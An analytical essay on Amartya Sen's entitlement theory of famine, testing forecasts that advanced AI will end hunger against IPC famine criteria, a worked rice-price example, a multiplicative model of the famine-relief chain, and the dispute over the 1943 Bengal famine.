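# Would advanced AI reduce famine if famines come from entitlement failure rather than scarcity?

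## What does it mean to call famine an entitlement failure?

Famine is mass hunger and death in a population that cannot get enough food. In the 1970s the Indian economist Amartya Sen argued that people starve because they cannot obtain food, and that a national shortage is only one way this can happen. He therefore argued that famine often can't be explained in the popular way, as the result of a drought, flood or war that cuts the harvest and leaves too little food. Sen used the word entitlement for what a person can lawfully obtain, and described famine as an entitlement failure on a large scale.

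The difference matters for any plan to end famine with technology. Some AI leaders and policy researchers expect advanced AI to end hunger through higher yields, faster growth and better logistics. Higher yields help when food is short, but they may do little where the shops are full and the hungry have no money, or where an army keeps food from reaching a town.

### When hunger counts as famine

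Governments and aid agencies mostly use the definition of famine in the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a UN-backed system that grades food crises from Phase 1 to Phase 5. According to the summary in Onmanorama (2026), households in Phase 4 (emergency) either lack so much food that acute malnutrition and deaths rise, or make up the shortfall through desperate measures such as selling their possessions. Households in Phase 5 (catastrophe or famine) have an extreme lack of food even after trying all such measures.

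The IPC (2025) classifies an area as in Famine when at least 20 percent of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30 percent of children under five are acutely malnourished, and at least 2 in every 10,000 people die each day. At that death rate, a district of 100,000 people would lose 20 people a day and about 7 percent of its population in a year. The threshold for children is 4 deaths per 10,000 children a day, according to Arif Husain, chief economist of the World Food Programme (the UN's food aid agency), in Eastleigh Voice's *What is the threshold for famine and how hunger is tracked*.

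Famine in this sense describes an area, so a household can be in Phase 5 while its district is not in Famine, either because too few neighbours share its condition or because malnutrition and deaths have not reached the thresholds. The IPC's *Sudan* (2026), a snapshot from May of that year, counted around 135,000 people in Phase 5 and listed 14 areas at risk of Famine. Because deaths must reach a threshold, the classification comes late, when many people have already died. It also does not measure total food supply, so a district with full granaries can meet all the thresholds.

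### Endowment, mapping and entitlement

Sen set out the theory several times, using different terms. The tidiest version, in Osmani's *The Entitlement Approach to Famine* (1993), has three parts.

A person's endowment is everything they own, including land, animals, tools and savings, as well as their skills and ability to work. The entitlement mapping is the set of rates at which the person can turn that endowment into goods. These rates include a farmer's crop yield, a labourer's wage relative to the price of food, and an unemployed person's benefit rate. The entitlement set contains every combination of goods the person could lawfully obtain from that endowment at those rates.

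Sen (1977), in *Starvation and Exchange Entitlements*, wrote x for the endowment and S(x) for the set of all bundles a person can acquire starting from x. The mapping is the rule S(·) that assigns such a set to every possible endowment. In the simplest case a person only trades, at fixed market prices p, and then

S(x) = {y : p·y ≤ p·x},

which is to say every bundle y that costs no more than the endowment would fetch. Farming, fishing or a state pension add further bundles. Let F stand for all the bundles that contain enough food to live on. An entitlement failure occurs when S(x) and F have no bundle in common, so that no way of using the endowment leads to enough food. Readers who go on to Sen (1981), in *Poverty and Famines*, the book that made the theory famous, will find the letters changed: there E(x) is the entitlement set and S is the set of endowments that lead to starvation.

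Osmani reads "lawfully" broadly, to cover custom as well as statute, since many farmers hold land by convention and have no deed. Looted food does not count towards an entitlement, and neither does charity, because nobody has a legal claim to it. So a family that survives on a charity's rations has still suffered an entitlement failure.

The entitlement set comes from the endowment and the mapping, so it can shrink only if one of those changes. Osmani divides these changes into four types, any of which could affect a fisherman who sells fish to buy rice. He may lose his boat (endowment loss). He may keep the boat but catch too little (production failure). He may catch as much as ever, but his fish may buy less rice than before (exchange failure). Or he may have depended on a state benefit that stops or no longer covers his food (transfer failure).

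### A rise in the price of rice

As an illustration, suppose a district has 60 kilograms of rice a week and a household needs 10 kilograms a week to survive. A farmer grows 12 kilograms and eats them. The other 48 go to market, where, for simplicity, three buyers spend all their money on rice. They are a farm labourer who earns 14 coins a week, a fisherman who sells 7 kilograms of fish a week at 2 coins a kilogram, and a depot that has 20 coins a week to buy rice for factory workers in the town. Together they have 48 coins for 48 kilograms, so rice costs 1 coin a kilogram.

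Then war orders reach the factories and the depot's budget rises to 66 coins. The labourer's wage rises slightly, to 16, and the price of fish stays the same. The buyers now spend 96 coins on the same 48 kilograms of rice, so its price doubles.

| | Money before | Rice before | Money after | Rice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | none | 12 kg | none | 12 kg |
| Labourer | 14 coins | 14 kg | 16 coins | 8 kg |
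| Fisherman | 14 coins | 14 kg | 14 coins | 7 kg |
| Town depot | 20 coins | 20 kg | 66 coins | 33 kg |
| Total | 48 coins | 60 kg | 96 coins | 60 kg |

The labourer and the fisherman have both fallen below 10 kilograms, although the district has as much rice as before. Neither has lost any of his endowment. The labourer is as strong as before and better paid, and the fisherman has the same boat and catch. Their mapping has worsened, so the same endowments now get them less food. In Sen's formula, the most food a person can get by trade is the amount of goods or labour he sells, multiplied by its price and divided by the price of food. A week of labour now gives 16/2 = 8 kilograms and a week's fish gives 14/2 = 7. Sen called this a trade entitlement failure. The farmer is unaffected because he never goes to market.

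Prices in wartime Bengal moved further than this. In records Sen collected from Birbhum district, the price of rice rose from 0.14 to 0.78 rupees a seer (a little under a kilogram) between December 1941 and May 1943. The daily wage of an unskilled male farm worker rose only from 0.37 to 0.50 rupees, so a day's work bought 0.64 seers of rice instead of about 2.6. In the local market at Bolpur, fish lost nearly three quarters of its value relative to rice over the same months, and a haircut lost more than four fifths. These ratios show who was in danger but not why rice became so expensive, and historians still dispute how much rice Bengal had in 1943.

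The same hunger can have different causes. Starting from the original prices, the fisherman would also have ended up with 7 kilograms of rice if either his catch or the price of fish had halved. Better nets would help with a poor catch, but they could make a slump in fish prices worse if every boat landed more.

Suppose instead that prices stay at their original level and a blight destroys half the farmer's crop. The harvest falls from 12 kilograms to 6, and the farmer starves. This is a direct entitlement failure, in which people who eat what they grow lose the harvest or the means of growing it. The district's rice has fallen by a tenth, from 60 kilograms to 54, but the market still holds 48 kilograms at the same price. The farmer has no money to buy any of it, which is why Sen warned that moving food into such an area will not help by itself. A blight-resistant seed would have prevented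 this failure.

People often depend on both their own produce and trade for food. Sen's example is the Ethiopian herder who drinks his herd's milk and also sells animals to buy grain, which provides more calories for the money. A drought that kills animals directly reduces his family's food supply. If meat prices then fall relative to grain prices, the family can also buy less grain with each animal it sells. The farmer with the blighted field will probably look for paid work, where he competes with the labourer.

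### Three readings of the claim

Scholars mean at least three things when they say that famines arise from entitlement failure, and much of the dispute over Sen comes from confusing them.

Read as a framework, the claim that famine is an entitlement failure is true by definition. Any event that starves people must do so by shrinking what they can obtain, and a failed harvest is one such event. Osmani stresses that entitlement failure includes famines caused by a fall in food supply, so the two cannot be competing explanations. Sen took the same view in *Poverty and Famines*, where he offered the approach as a framework for analysis and left the cause of each famine to be found case by case.

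Osmani defends the definition against some economists' complaint that Sen had put a fancy name on ideas they already had. Although the definition excludes nothing, Osmani argues that it helps investigators look in better places. Total food supply cannot explain a famine that happens without a fall in supply. Even when supply has fallen, the total cannot explain why the labourer starved and the farmer next door did not. A separate account of each group's endowment and mapping can explain that difference.

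On this reading, technology can affect famine through yields, wages, prices and benefits, since all of these help determine how much food a person can obtain. "AI will double crop yields" is therefore an incomplete claim about famine until someone adds who will own the extra crop, what will happen to the wages of people who used to do the harvesting, and what the landless will pay for the food.

As an **empirical hypothesis**, entitlement failure means that in many famines total food did not fall enough to explain the deaths. Sen (1981), in *Ingredients of Famine Analysis*, argued that famines often strike when food supply per head is moderate to good, and applied the entitlement approach to Bengal in 1943, the Ethiopian province of Wollo in 1973 and Bangladesh in 1974. The opposing theory, called food availability decline, is that famines come from a fall in the total food of a country or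 region. Sen's hypothesis is that famine can occur without such a decline, and he never denied that a decline can cause one. Food per head did fall, for example, before the famines of the early 1970s in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara.

Many readers thought the claim was stronger than it is, and Osmani traces the misunderstanding to Sen's early wording. In 1977 Sen wrote of "exchange entitlements" and left out starvation caused by a lost harvest or lost assets. Under that narrow definition, a crop failure was an alternative to an entitlement failure. Sen widened the definition in 1981, but by then people were already treating the two as competing explanations.

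Extra food can help even if the hypothesis is right. Some critics inferred that a famine without a fall in supply gives no reason to import food. In *Food, Economics and Entitlements*, a 1985 lecture, Sen called this a dangerous piece of nonsense, because more food on the market lowers the price the victims face. How much the food helps depends on how it reaches them. In the invented district after the price rise, the labourer is 2 kilograms short and the fisherman 3, so giving them 5 kilograms would be enough. If the food were sold on the open market instead, it would take about 21 kilograms to bring the price down to 1.4 coins, at which the fisherman can afford his 10 kilograms, and the depot would buy about 14 of the 21. Real townspeople would stop buying more rice once they had enough, so the difference between the amounts needed would be smaller, but it would not disappear while richer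 buyers still wanted more.

Cash would also work, even with no extra rice. Giving the two households about 17 coins would let each buy 10 kilograms. The price would rise further, from 2 coins to about 2.4, and the depot would get 28 kilograms instead of 33. Sen explained in the lecture that when supply is fixed, the rise in price moves food from other people to the famine's victims.

On the empirical reading, then, higher yields matter less for preventing famine, and anything that raises the incomes of the poor, steadies prices or gets payments to the right people matters more. This reading also changes what forecasters need to watch. Sen distinguished boom famines, such as Bengal's, in which one group's new wealth drives up the price of food, from slump famines, in which people lose their incomes and food prices may barely move. A forecaster who watches only harvests, or only prices, will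 miss some famines. Sen thought it was hopeless to look for a single reliable indicator and wanted analysts to track wages, employment, prices and output together, group by group.

The remaining reading treats an entitlement failure as a **violation**, based on the legal meaning of "entitlement". If soldiers take the farmer's 12 kilograms of rice, the rice still legally belongs to the farmer, and the entitlement set S(x) still contains it. The soldiers have violated the entitlement, but the entitlement itself has not failed.

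Sen conceded in *Poverty and Famines* that where seizures of this kind matter, "the entitlement approach to famines will be defective". A footnote gives the example of Szechwan, China, in 1925, where one army left with the pack animals and grain, and the troops who replaced it took what remained. Sen judged such cases exceptional. He wrote in 1981 that most recent famines had happened under law and order, and that in Bengal people died in front of well-stocked food shops that the state protected. He concluded that "starvation deaths can reflect legality with a vengeance." Twelve years later, Osmani still considered mass starvation through illegal seizure very unusual.

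That judgement now looks wrong. Watts (1991), in *Entitlements or Empowerment?*, already described civil wars in which hunger served to weaken hostile populations, and reported that both the government and the rebels had interrupted food relief in southern Sudan. Devereux (2001), in *Sen's Entitlement Approach*, concluded that violations of entitlement are typical of the emergencies behind most contemporary famines. The famines that the IPC identified in 2025, in Gaza Governorate and parts of Sudan, fit this description. UNHCR's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* names conflict and restricted humanitarian access as the main drivers. Jenny Edkins, a scholar of international politics, and Alex de Waal, who has studied famine in Sudan since the 1980s, go further and treat mass starvation as something that people do to other people.

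Osmani, defending Sen against a critic who cited wars, points out that no amount of money entitles a person to food if it cannot buy any. A siege can therefore appear in the framework as a collapse of the mapping, because the besieged still have their savings but can no longer buy bread with them. This seems correct but incomplete, since the description would be the same if a landslide had closed the road. It leaves out the besieger, who can respond to each attempt at relief, and a remedy that ignores the besieger is likely to fail.

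This reading is the least hopeful for technology. A larger harvest gives an armed group more to seize, and cash buys little in a town that lorries can't enter. Satellite images can document burned fields and blocked roads, and better routing may get some convoys through. Beyond that, much depends on whether anyone with power over the armed group wants it to stop. Sen's separate argument about democracy and a free press is relevant to that question.

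### What else the theory leaves out

Sen acknowledged four limitations of the entitlement approach, each of which Devereux later examined: the use of force, unclear ownership, starvation by choice, and death from disease.

Ownership is unclear when people own things in common. A village's shared grazing land is not part of any one person's endowment, yet losing it could ruin everyone there. Sen accepted that entitlements may be "fuzzy" in such cases but thought that large shifts would still be visible. Devereux considers the problem deeper, because the analysis starts from separate individuals and so gives too little weight to the non-market institutions that determine who gets what. The same problem arises within families. The rice a labourer buys may not be shared equally with his wife and daughters, and Sen agreed in the 1985 lecture that the approach would need to be extended to cover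 this.

De Waal found that families in African famines commonly chose to go hungry rather than sell the animals and tools they needed to make a living the following year. If famine means that no bundle of goods available to a person contains enough food, these families seem not to qualify, because they could have sold their assets and eaten. Osmani answers by defining the entitlement set over more than one season. A fisherman who sells his boat can eat this season but will starve the next, so he has no way to feed himself in both, and his entitlement over the two seasons has failed even if he keeps the boat and goes hungry now. This answer is sound, and it also matters for relief, because aid that arrives after he has sold the boat is too late to save his livelihood.

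Disease is the more serious problem for the entitlement account. Sen noted in 1981 that epidemics cause most of the deaths in some famines. UNICEF USA's *What Is Famine?* describes the death threshold as covering both outright starvation and the combined effects of malnutrition and disease. De Waal's study of the 1984–85 famine in Darfur, in western Sudan, found that the risk of dying had little to do with how much command over food a household had lost. It depended much more on the upheaval around the famine, as people left home and gathered in places with bad water and poor sanitation, where infections spread.

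Osmani grants that this argument "has considerable force" but replies that it concerns a different question. Sen wanted to explain how famines begin, and they begin when people lose access to food. De Waal was explaining how a famine develops once it has begun, which no theory of food entitlement could do alone. The reply works as a defence of Sen's theory, but it does less to help anyone trying to save lives. If deaths do not follow the loss of food, a relief programme could feed every household short of food and many people could still die. Children would also need measles vaccines, and wells would have to be kept clean.

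## What do optimists expect AI to do about hunger?

Optimists about AI mostly write about chronic hunger and poverty, and few of their forecasts mention famine. *AI to Fight World Hunger* (Swanson, Curtis and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of undernourished people at up to 696 million and the number who cannot afford a healthy diet at 2.7 billion. Many of the 696 million live in peaceful countries, where a slow rise in income would help them, but the roughly 135,000 people in Phase 5 in Sudan were living through a war. A forecast could therefore be right about chronic hunger and have little bearing on famine.

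### Amodei's second Green Revolution

The most detailed forecast is in Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes what might happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives if all goes well, and he calls his predictions guesses. By "powerful AI" he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at once.

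Better fertilisers, pesticides and machinery raised crop yields enormously in the twentieth century and saved millions of people from hunger. Amodei thinks AI could bring a second Green Revolution by finding more such advances and making agricultural supply chains more efficient. Project Syndicate's *The Second Green Revolution Will Be Digitized* had already made a similar case for robotics and AI. Amodei's one short paragraph on food does not mention famine or discuss who could afford the extra food.

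Amodei's hopes for economic growth could matter more. As a "dream scenario", he suggests that poor countries might grow by 20 percent a year, with half of that coming from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. The first half has a precedent, since several East Asian economies grew by about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century. Amodei puts income per head in sub-Saharan Africa at about $2,000 and says that 20 percent growth would bring it to China's present level in five to ten years. China's figure is around $13,000, so it would take about ten years, because $2,000 growing at that rate becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Population growth would delay the date further.

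Amodei stresses that none of this would happen by default. He is less confident that AI can fix poverty than that it can invent things, and he names corruption as an obstacle, since corruption and poverty make each other worse. He also doubts that AI could solve the "socialist calculation problem", the question of whether a central planner could know enough to run an economy without markets. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson suggested to him that companies such as Walmart may already be gathering that kind of knowledge. If Amodei is right, most food will still be distributed through markets, where it goes to people with money, which is how the labourer and the fisherman in the invented district went hungry.

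Amodei is gloomier about war. He sees "no strong reason" to think AI will favour peace or democracy, because both sides in a conflict can use it, and it may give autocrats better propaganda and surveillance. He has some hope that AI would favour democracy if democracies controlled the most powerful systems.

In 2026, Amodei kept his growth forecast but put more emphasis on who would gain. In January, he repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology* that growth of 10 to 20 percent a year might be possible, and called it a double-edged sword. He feared that wages could become very low for many people and that wealth could concentrate around Silicon Valley. In February, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that growth would come easily, but the distribution of wealth and political freedom would not. He worried most about poor countries without functioning markets, where he thought the benefits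 would not arrive on their own. He also hoped that AI might somehow weaken authoritarian governments, but didn't know whether it would. At a summit in India that month, he suggested that the country's economy might grow 25 percent a year (Business Today, 2026).

Some economists who expect a great deal of AI still think such growth rates are far too high. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in advanced economies within 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 percent more reasonable. This estimate may not apply to poor countries, which can sometimes grow faster by adopting technology that rich countries already use. But in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, Proenca (2026) argues that AI may make catching up harder, and that if poor countries fail to catch up, hundreds of millions of people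 will be left behind in hunger and deprivation.

### Abundance, warnings and aid

Elon Musk makes a larger and vaguer claim. At Davos in January 2026, he called AI and robotics a "pathway to abundance" that could eliminate poverty (Akram, 2026, *Elon Musk at Davos 2026*). In July he told *The Economist* that money would not matter by 2036, because machines would make more goods and services than anyone could use. *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the investor Vinod Khosla, in reply, accepted the prediction "only if the politics permits this great abundance."

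If every price fell to zero, as Musk's claim implies when taken literally, anyone could afford food. That would eliminate trade entitlement failure, one of the main causes of famine. But if food still cost something, wages could fall by more than prices. If food prices halved while wages fell by three quarters, a day's work would buy half as much food as before. Even free food could be blocked at a checkpoint, which is one place where Khosla's condition about politics applies.

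Swanson and colleagues expect AI to help most with early warning of food crises, crop breeding and advice to farmers. They also warn that AI could make access to information more unequal and threaten farmers' control of their data, and they want tools that work in local languages. A paper on breeding from the think tank CSIS, *AI and Global Food Security*, says it "remains to be seen" how the new methods will change the lives of people who are short of food. Its companion paper on precision farming, *AI & Global Food Security*, gives a reason for hope about farm advice: a single adviser may be responsible for thousands of farms, and software could share the work.

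Of the optimists, David Miliband comes closest to discussing famine. He is a former British foreign secretary who has led the International Rescue Committee, an aid agency. In *Who Will Benefit From the AI Revolution?*, Miliband (2026) argues that AI, which is making fortunes in Silicon Valley, can also help the poorest people.

### Which part of an entitlement would each gain change?

The table matches each promised gain to production, exchange or transfer, the three ways in which a person's endowment turns into food.

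| Promised gain | Who expects it | What it acts on | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher yields, better farm advice | Amodei; Swanson and colleagues | Production | Hungry people own the crop, or its price falls |
| Cheaper supply chains | Amodei | Exchange | Traders pass on the saving |
| Very fast growth | Amodei | Exchange | Poor people's earnings rise faster than food prices |
| Nearly free goods | Musk | Exchange | The goods reach the hungry |
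| Help with claiming state benefits | Amodei | Transfer | The state owes a benefit and can pay it |
| Earlier warnings | Swanson and colleagues | None | Somebody acts on them |
| Better humanitarian aid | Miliband | None, strictly | Donors pay and armed groups allow it in |
| New vaccines and treatments | Amodei | None | Health workers can reach the sick |

Amodei imagines an AI that helps each person get all the state benefits they are legally owed, and he describes it in terms close to Sen's. By Sen's definition, these benefits are already part of a person's entitlement, so the AI would help them collect the benefits without enlarging the entitlement. This could matter a good deal in a country with a large welfare programme and a confusing application form, but it would do little in a country with no programme.

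Humanitarian aid counts as "none" because charity is not an entitlement, but it can still keep people alive. The same is true of medicine, the area where Amodei is most confident. He expects AI to help prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, and guesses that about half of its health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. He notes that a single-dose malaria vaccine would be far easier to distribute than repeated treatment. Infections cause most of the deaths in some famines, so AI might reduce famine deaths through vaccines even if it did nothing about food.

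None of these forecasters promises that AI will stop an army from seizing grain or closing a road.

### From a warning to a meal

Warnings and aid save lives only as part of a longer sequence. Someone has to see the crisis coming, someone with authority has to act, donors have to pay, the aid has to go to the people who would otherwise die, and whoever controls the roads has to let it through. A simple test of any AI tool is to multiply the chances:

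share of deaths averted = seen × acted on × funded × directed × let through

Each term is the chance that a step succeeds, given that the earlier steps did. The formula assumes that everyone the aid reaches survives, which overstates survival where disease is spreading.

In this invented example, a famine would kill 100,000 people if nobody responded. The first row below gives the starting chances, and the other rows change some of them.

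| | Seen | Acted on | Funded | Directed | Let through | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2,520 |
| Near-perfect forecasting | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 4,116 |
| Near-perfect forecasting and targeting | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 5,762 |
| Old forecasts, twice the action and access | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 10,080 |

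Near-perfect forecasting saves about 1,600 more people, which is well worthwhile, but nearly 96,000 still die. Flawless forecasting and targeting together could avert at most 6,000 deaths, because the chances of the other three steps multiply to 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.06. Doubling the chances of action and access saves many more people, even without better forecasts.

The chain describes rescue, so it leaves out anything that reduces the number of people in danger. If growth or better seeds halved that number to 50,000, they would prevent more deaths than any row of the table. This is the strongest argument for Amodei's emphasis on growth. It depends on the growth reaching the people at risk, and it is weakest where an army is causing the hunger, because an army can besiege richer people too.

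Economists have studied bottlenecks of this kind in the economy as a whole. In the weak-link models of Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, output depends on many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so the tasks that AI does badly limit the gains from those it does well. Here is a simple version. Let a be the amount of work done on tasks AI can do and h the amount done on the rest, with both starting at 1 and each making up half the economy. If output is

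Y = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/h),

then Y also starts at 1, and even an unlimited supply of a can only raise it to 2. Jones notes in a set of slides that 150 years of automation, including electricity and computers, never pushed growth above its usual 2 percent or so a year. He adds that a world transformed by AI would have an enormous amount of income to redistribute, and asks what would happen to developing economies.

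The number of lives saved depends on the success rates of every step in the famine chain multiplied together, so doubling any one rate doubles the number of lives saved, however low the others are. But a step that already succeeds 60 percent of the time cannot double its rate, and the weak steps have much more room to improve.

The main objection to the test is that the steps affect one another. Amodei accepts that intelligence runs into bottlenecks, and gives the example that hiring more pilots doesn't help an air force that is short of planes. He expects AI to find ways around many of them over time. In a famine, a cheap and early forecast might do this by triggering the automatic release of money under a rule agreed beforehand, or by letting an agency move food into a district before fighting closes the road. If near-perfect forecasting also raised the chance of action to 0.60, of funding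 to 0.70 and of access to 0.40, the response would avert about 11,500 deaths instead of 4,116, and most of the forecast's benefit would come from its effect on the other steps.

This objection is sound, so accuracy alone is not enough to judge a forecasting tool. The formula still holds, because each chance already depends on the steps before it, but it is a mistake to improve one number and assume the others stay the same. Better forecasting can also reduce the chance of access. A government embarrassed by a public forecast might expel the aid agencies, and an armed group could use the forecast maps to decide which roads to block. If near-perfect forecasting halved the chance of access to 0.15, the response would avert only 2,058 deaths, fewer than with the poor forecasts at the start.

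## Do famines happen because food runs short?

Sen's best-known example of a famine without a large fall in food supply is Bengal in 1943, though scholars still dispute whether it fits. The famine killed between two and four million of the roughly 60 million people in Bengal, then a province of British India. About half died of hunger and half in the epidemics that followed. The official Famine Inquiry Commission reported in 1945 that the main cause was a shortage of rice. Sen reworked the Commission's figures and concluded that Bengal had suffered no remarkable shortage.

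### Sen's case

Bengal's farmers grew three rice crops a year. The winter crop, which they cut around December and sold over the following months, provided nearly three quarters of the rice, so the food supply of 1943 depended mainly on the harvest of December 1942. A cyclone struck the coast in October 1942, torrential rain and a fungal disease followed, and the winter crop was 17 percent below the average of the previous four years, according to official figures.

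Sen added that crop to the smaller crops of 1943 and to net imports. The total was about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years but 13 percent above the total for 1941, when there was no famine. He then adjusted the figures, choosing assumptions that favoured the shortage theory. Including wheat reduced the margin over 1941 to 11 percent. Allowing for population growth reduced it to 9 percent, and leaving out the extra grain that arrived in the last quarter of 1943, too late for many of the starving, reduced it to 7 percent.

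Prices changed much more than supply did. In December 1941 a maund of rice (about 37 kilograms) cost about 7 rupees wholesale in Calcutta. It cost 13 to 14 rupees a year later, 21 in March 1943 and 37 in August. Unofficial reports that autumn put the price at 80 rupees in Chittagong and 105 in Dacca, both in the east. Across the province, farm wages rose by 25 to 30 percent between 1939–40 and 1943 while grain prices nearly quadrupled, so a day's work bought only about a third as much grain.

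After the famine, the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis and his colleagues surveyed a fifth of the families in 386 villages. Sen used their results to calculate what share of families in each occupation became destitute in the four years before January 1943 and in the sixteen months after.

| Main occupation | Jan 1939 to Jan 1943 | Jan 1943 to May 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Transport | 2.4% | 6.0% |
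| Husking rice | 3.6% | 4.7% |
| Farm labour | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| Crafts | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| Trade | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Peasant farming and sharecropping | 0.7% | 1.3% |

Fishing families were about seven times as likely as peasant families to become destitute, but farm labourers made up the largest group of the destitute. A separate study of five villages in Faridpur district suggests that the famine wiped out 40 percent of labouring families there, compared with 6 percent of peasants and sharecroppers.

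Sen's theory predicts this pattern, as in the invented district, but a shortage would produce much the same one. When rice runs short, its price rises until some people stop buying, and the poorest stop first. The agricultural economist Peter Bowbrick (2022) points out in *Entitlement and food availability decline (FAD)* that as early as the 1870s, officials had described which occupational groups were most likely to die in Indian famines. The survey is good evidence of who couldn't get enough rice, but it can't establish how much rice there was.

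### How the war drove up the price of rice

Sen traced the price rise first to wartime spending. India paid for military construction and supplies largely by printing money. Britain had agreed to repay more than half the cost later, and the rules allowed India's central bank to count the promised sterling as an asset and issue notes worth about two and a half times as much. Soldiers, builders and factory workers could then pay more for rice. Most farm labourers didn't share in the boom, and their wages adjusted slowly because prices had been stable for decades.

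In March 1942 Japan captured Rangoon, in Burma, and Bengal's imports of Burmese rice stopped. Those imports had met only a small part of Bengal's needs, but Ceylon and other parts of India had also relied on Burmese rice, and some of them now bought from Bengal. In January 1943 the viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, told Bengal's premier to find more rice for Ceylon "even if Bengal itself went short".

Meanwhile, officials who feared a Japanese landing removed about 40,000 tons of rice from three coastal districts. That was less than half a percent of what Bengal ate in a year, and most of it was later sold within the province. Officials also took or destroyed boats that could carry more than about ten people. This probably did more harm, because goods travelled by river and many families lived by fishing. In entitlement terms, fishing families lost part of their endowment, which helps to explain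 why they are at the top of the table.

Provincial governments also banned exports of grain to protect their own consumers. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda (2010) shows the effect on prices in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*. In early June 1943 a maund of rice cost 30.5 rupees at Chandpur in Bengal, about 18 at Purnea in neighbouring Bihar and 6.25 at Larkana in Sind, in the far west of India. A central plan was supposed to bring Bengal 370,000 tons of rice from other provinces in the year from December 1942, but only 44,000 tons arrived in the first seven months. The government of India ordered free trade among the eastern provinces in May 1943 and abandoned it in July, after prices rose in the provinces next to Bengal.

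Within Bengal, the government put Calcutta first because the city's workers produced more than half of India's war supplies. Employers and public bodies ran schemes that guaranteed food to over a million workers and their families. Officials seized rice from mills and warehouses around the city in December 1942, and from March 1943 they bought rice in the countryside at market prices, which rose steeply as a result. The government acted much like the town depot in the invented district. Starving villagers walked to Calcutta, where at least 100,000 destitute people were living by October.

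Only London could provide the ships for large imports. In December 1942 the government of India asked for ships to import 600,000 tons of wheat, and in January London refused most of the request. On 31 July, when the famine was well under way, the war cabinet offered 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley and no more than 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, which was to wait at Colombo for instructions. In September it decided it could not divert ships to carry grain to India before the next harvest. Leo Amery, the minister responsible for India, had asked for more. He wrote in his diary that Churchill might be right, "from the war point of view", to care less about starving Bengalis than about starving Greeks, but gave too little weight to Britain's sense of responsibility for its empire.

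### The case for a real shortage

Ó Gráda also blames the war for the famine, but he thinks that Bengal was short of rice and that the authorities knew it. Even a normal crop of about 9 million tons provided only about a pound of rice a day for each adult man or equivalent, or less than 2,000 calories, so even a small shortfall was dangerous. The year 1941 is also a low baseline for comparison, because the winter crop before it had been very poor. Bowbrick notes that 1941 brought shortages and isolated outbreaks of famine, which officials contained with relief.

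The harvest figures are open to doubt. In a 2011 exchange with Sen in *The New York Review of Books*, the historian Mark Tauger objected that they came mainly from forecasts and left out a catastrophic attack of brown spot, a fungal disease of rice. He cited plant scientists who found that the strain was exceptionally virulent, that none of the common varieties could resist it and that the weather in late 1942 favoured its spread all over Bengal. Only 10 percent of the crop survived in the Bankura and Chinsurah areas, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

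Sen replied that Tauger's crop data came from two research stations in a province of 27 districts, and that none of the scientists had estimated the harvest of Bengal as a whole. He said he had used the Commission's corrected figures as well as the raw forecasts. The Commission finished its work in 1945, when it could take account of the cyclone and the disease, and it still judged the shortage in the winter crop less serious than the one before 1941.

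Sen is right that nobody measured the disease across the province. But the correction he describes was to the area under rice, while a fungus reduces the yield per acre. Tauger says that both of the Commission's tables used the same forecast yields, and Sen's reply does not show that anyone measured the yields again. If the winter crop made up about 70 percent of the 1943 supply and was an eighth smaller than the official figure, total supply would be about 9 percent lower, enough to eliminate the 9 percent increase in supply per head that Sen finds between 1941 and 1943.

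The amount of rice left over from earlier harvests is also uncertain. The Commission guessed that Bengal began 1943 with enough for about six weeks, while one of its members, Afzal Husain, thought that any true surplus had vanished years before. Bowbrick gives normal consumption as 9.6 million tons a year, so the two guesses differ by about 1.1 million tons. Sen's lowest estimate of the 1943 supply, which includes wheat, is 9.07 million tons, which is short of normal consumption by about half a million tons, or 20 days' food. On these rough figures, six weeks of leftover rice would have covered the gap twice over, but with none Bengal would have run out of food before the year ended.

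Sen tried to work around the lack of data by averaging supply over several years. The average for 1942 and 1943 was the highest of any two-year period in his series, which gives little reason to expect unusually low stocks. Bowbrick's own account partly supports this conclusion. He believes most hoarding took place in 1942, when rice was still affordable, and accepts that this would have left more rice than usual in private hands at the start of 1943.

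Bowbrick argues that redistribution alone could not have caused the Bengal famine. The core of his argument is that if there was enough rice, someone must have eaten or kept what the victims went without. He thinks the famine affected two thirds of Bengal's 60 million people. If they ate a fifth less than usual, the other 20 million would have had to eat 40 percent more, at record prices, which is hard to believe. The argument is weaker if the hunger was concentrated. If 10 million people ate half as much as usual, the other 50 million would have needed to eat only 10 percent more, and less than that if the victims had small rations to begin with.

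Some of the missing rice could also have been in storage. Sen argued that farmers and traders held back much of the winter crop. They had good reason to, since the price had more than doubled in a year while borrowing in Calcutta cost about 7 percent. Bowbrick answers that a trader who buys rice in January and sells it in August only moves it to a month when people are hungrier. Storing rice worsens a famine over the whole year only if it is still in storage when the next crop comes in.

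The government searched for these hoards. In June 1943 village committees, with 30,000 temporary workers, took stock of the rice in the countryside, and in August 2,850 officers visited 250,000 homes and businesses in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah. The rural search found a little over 300,000 tons, or about 11 days' food for the province, and the Bengal government said that hardly any of it was surplus. Ó Gráda adds that prices fell less after the next harvest than they should have if traders had been releasing large hidden stocks. Of 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July, only 43 concerned rice. The police may have missed the bigger rice dealers, but together these findings make huge hoards unlikely.

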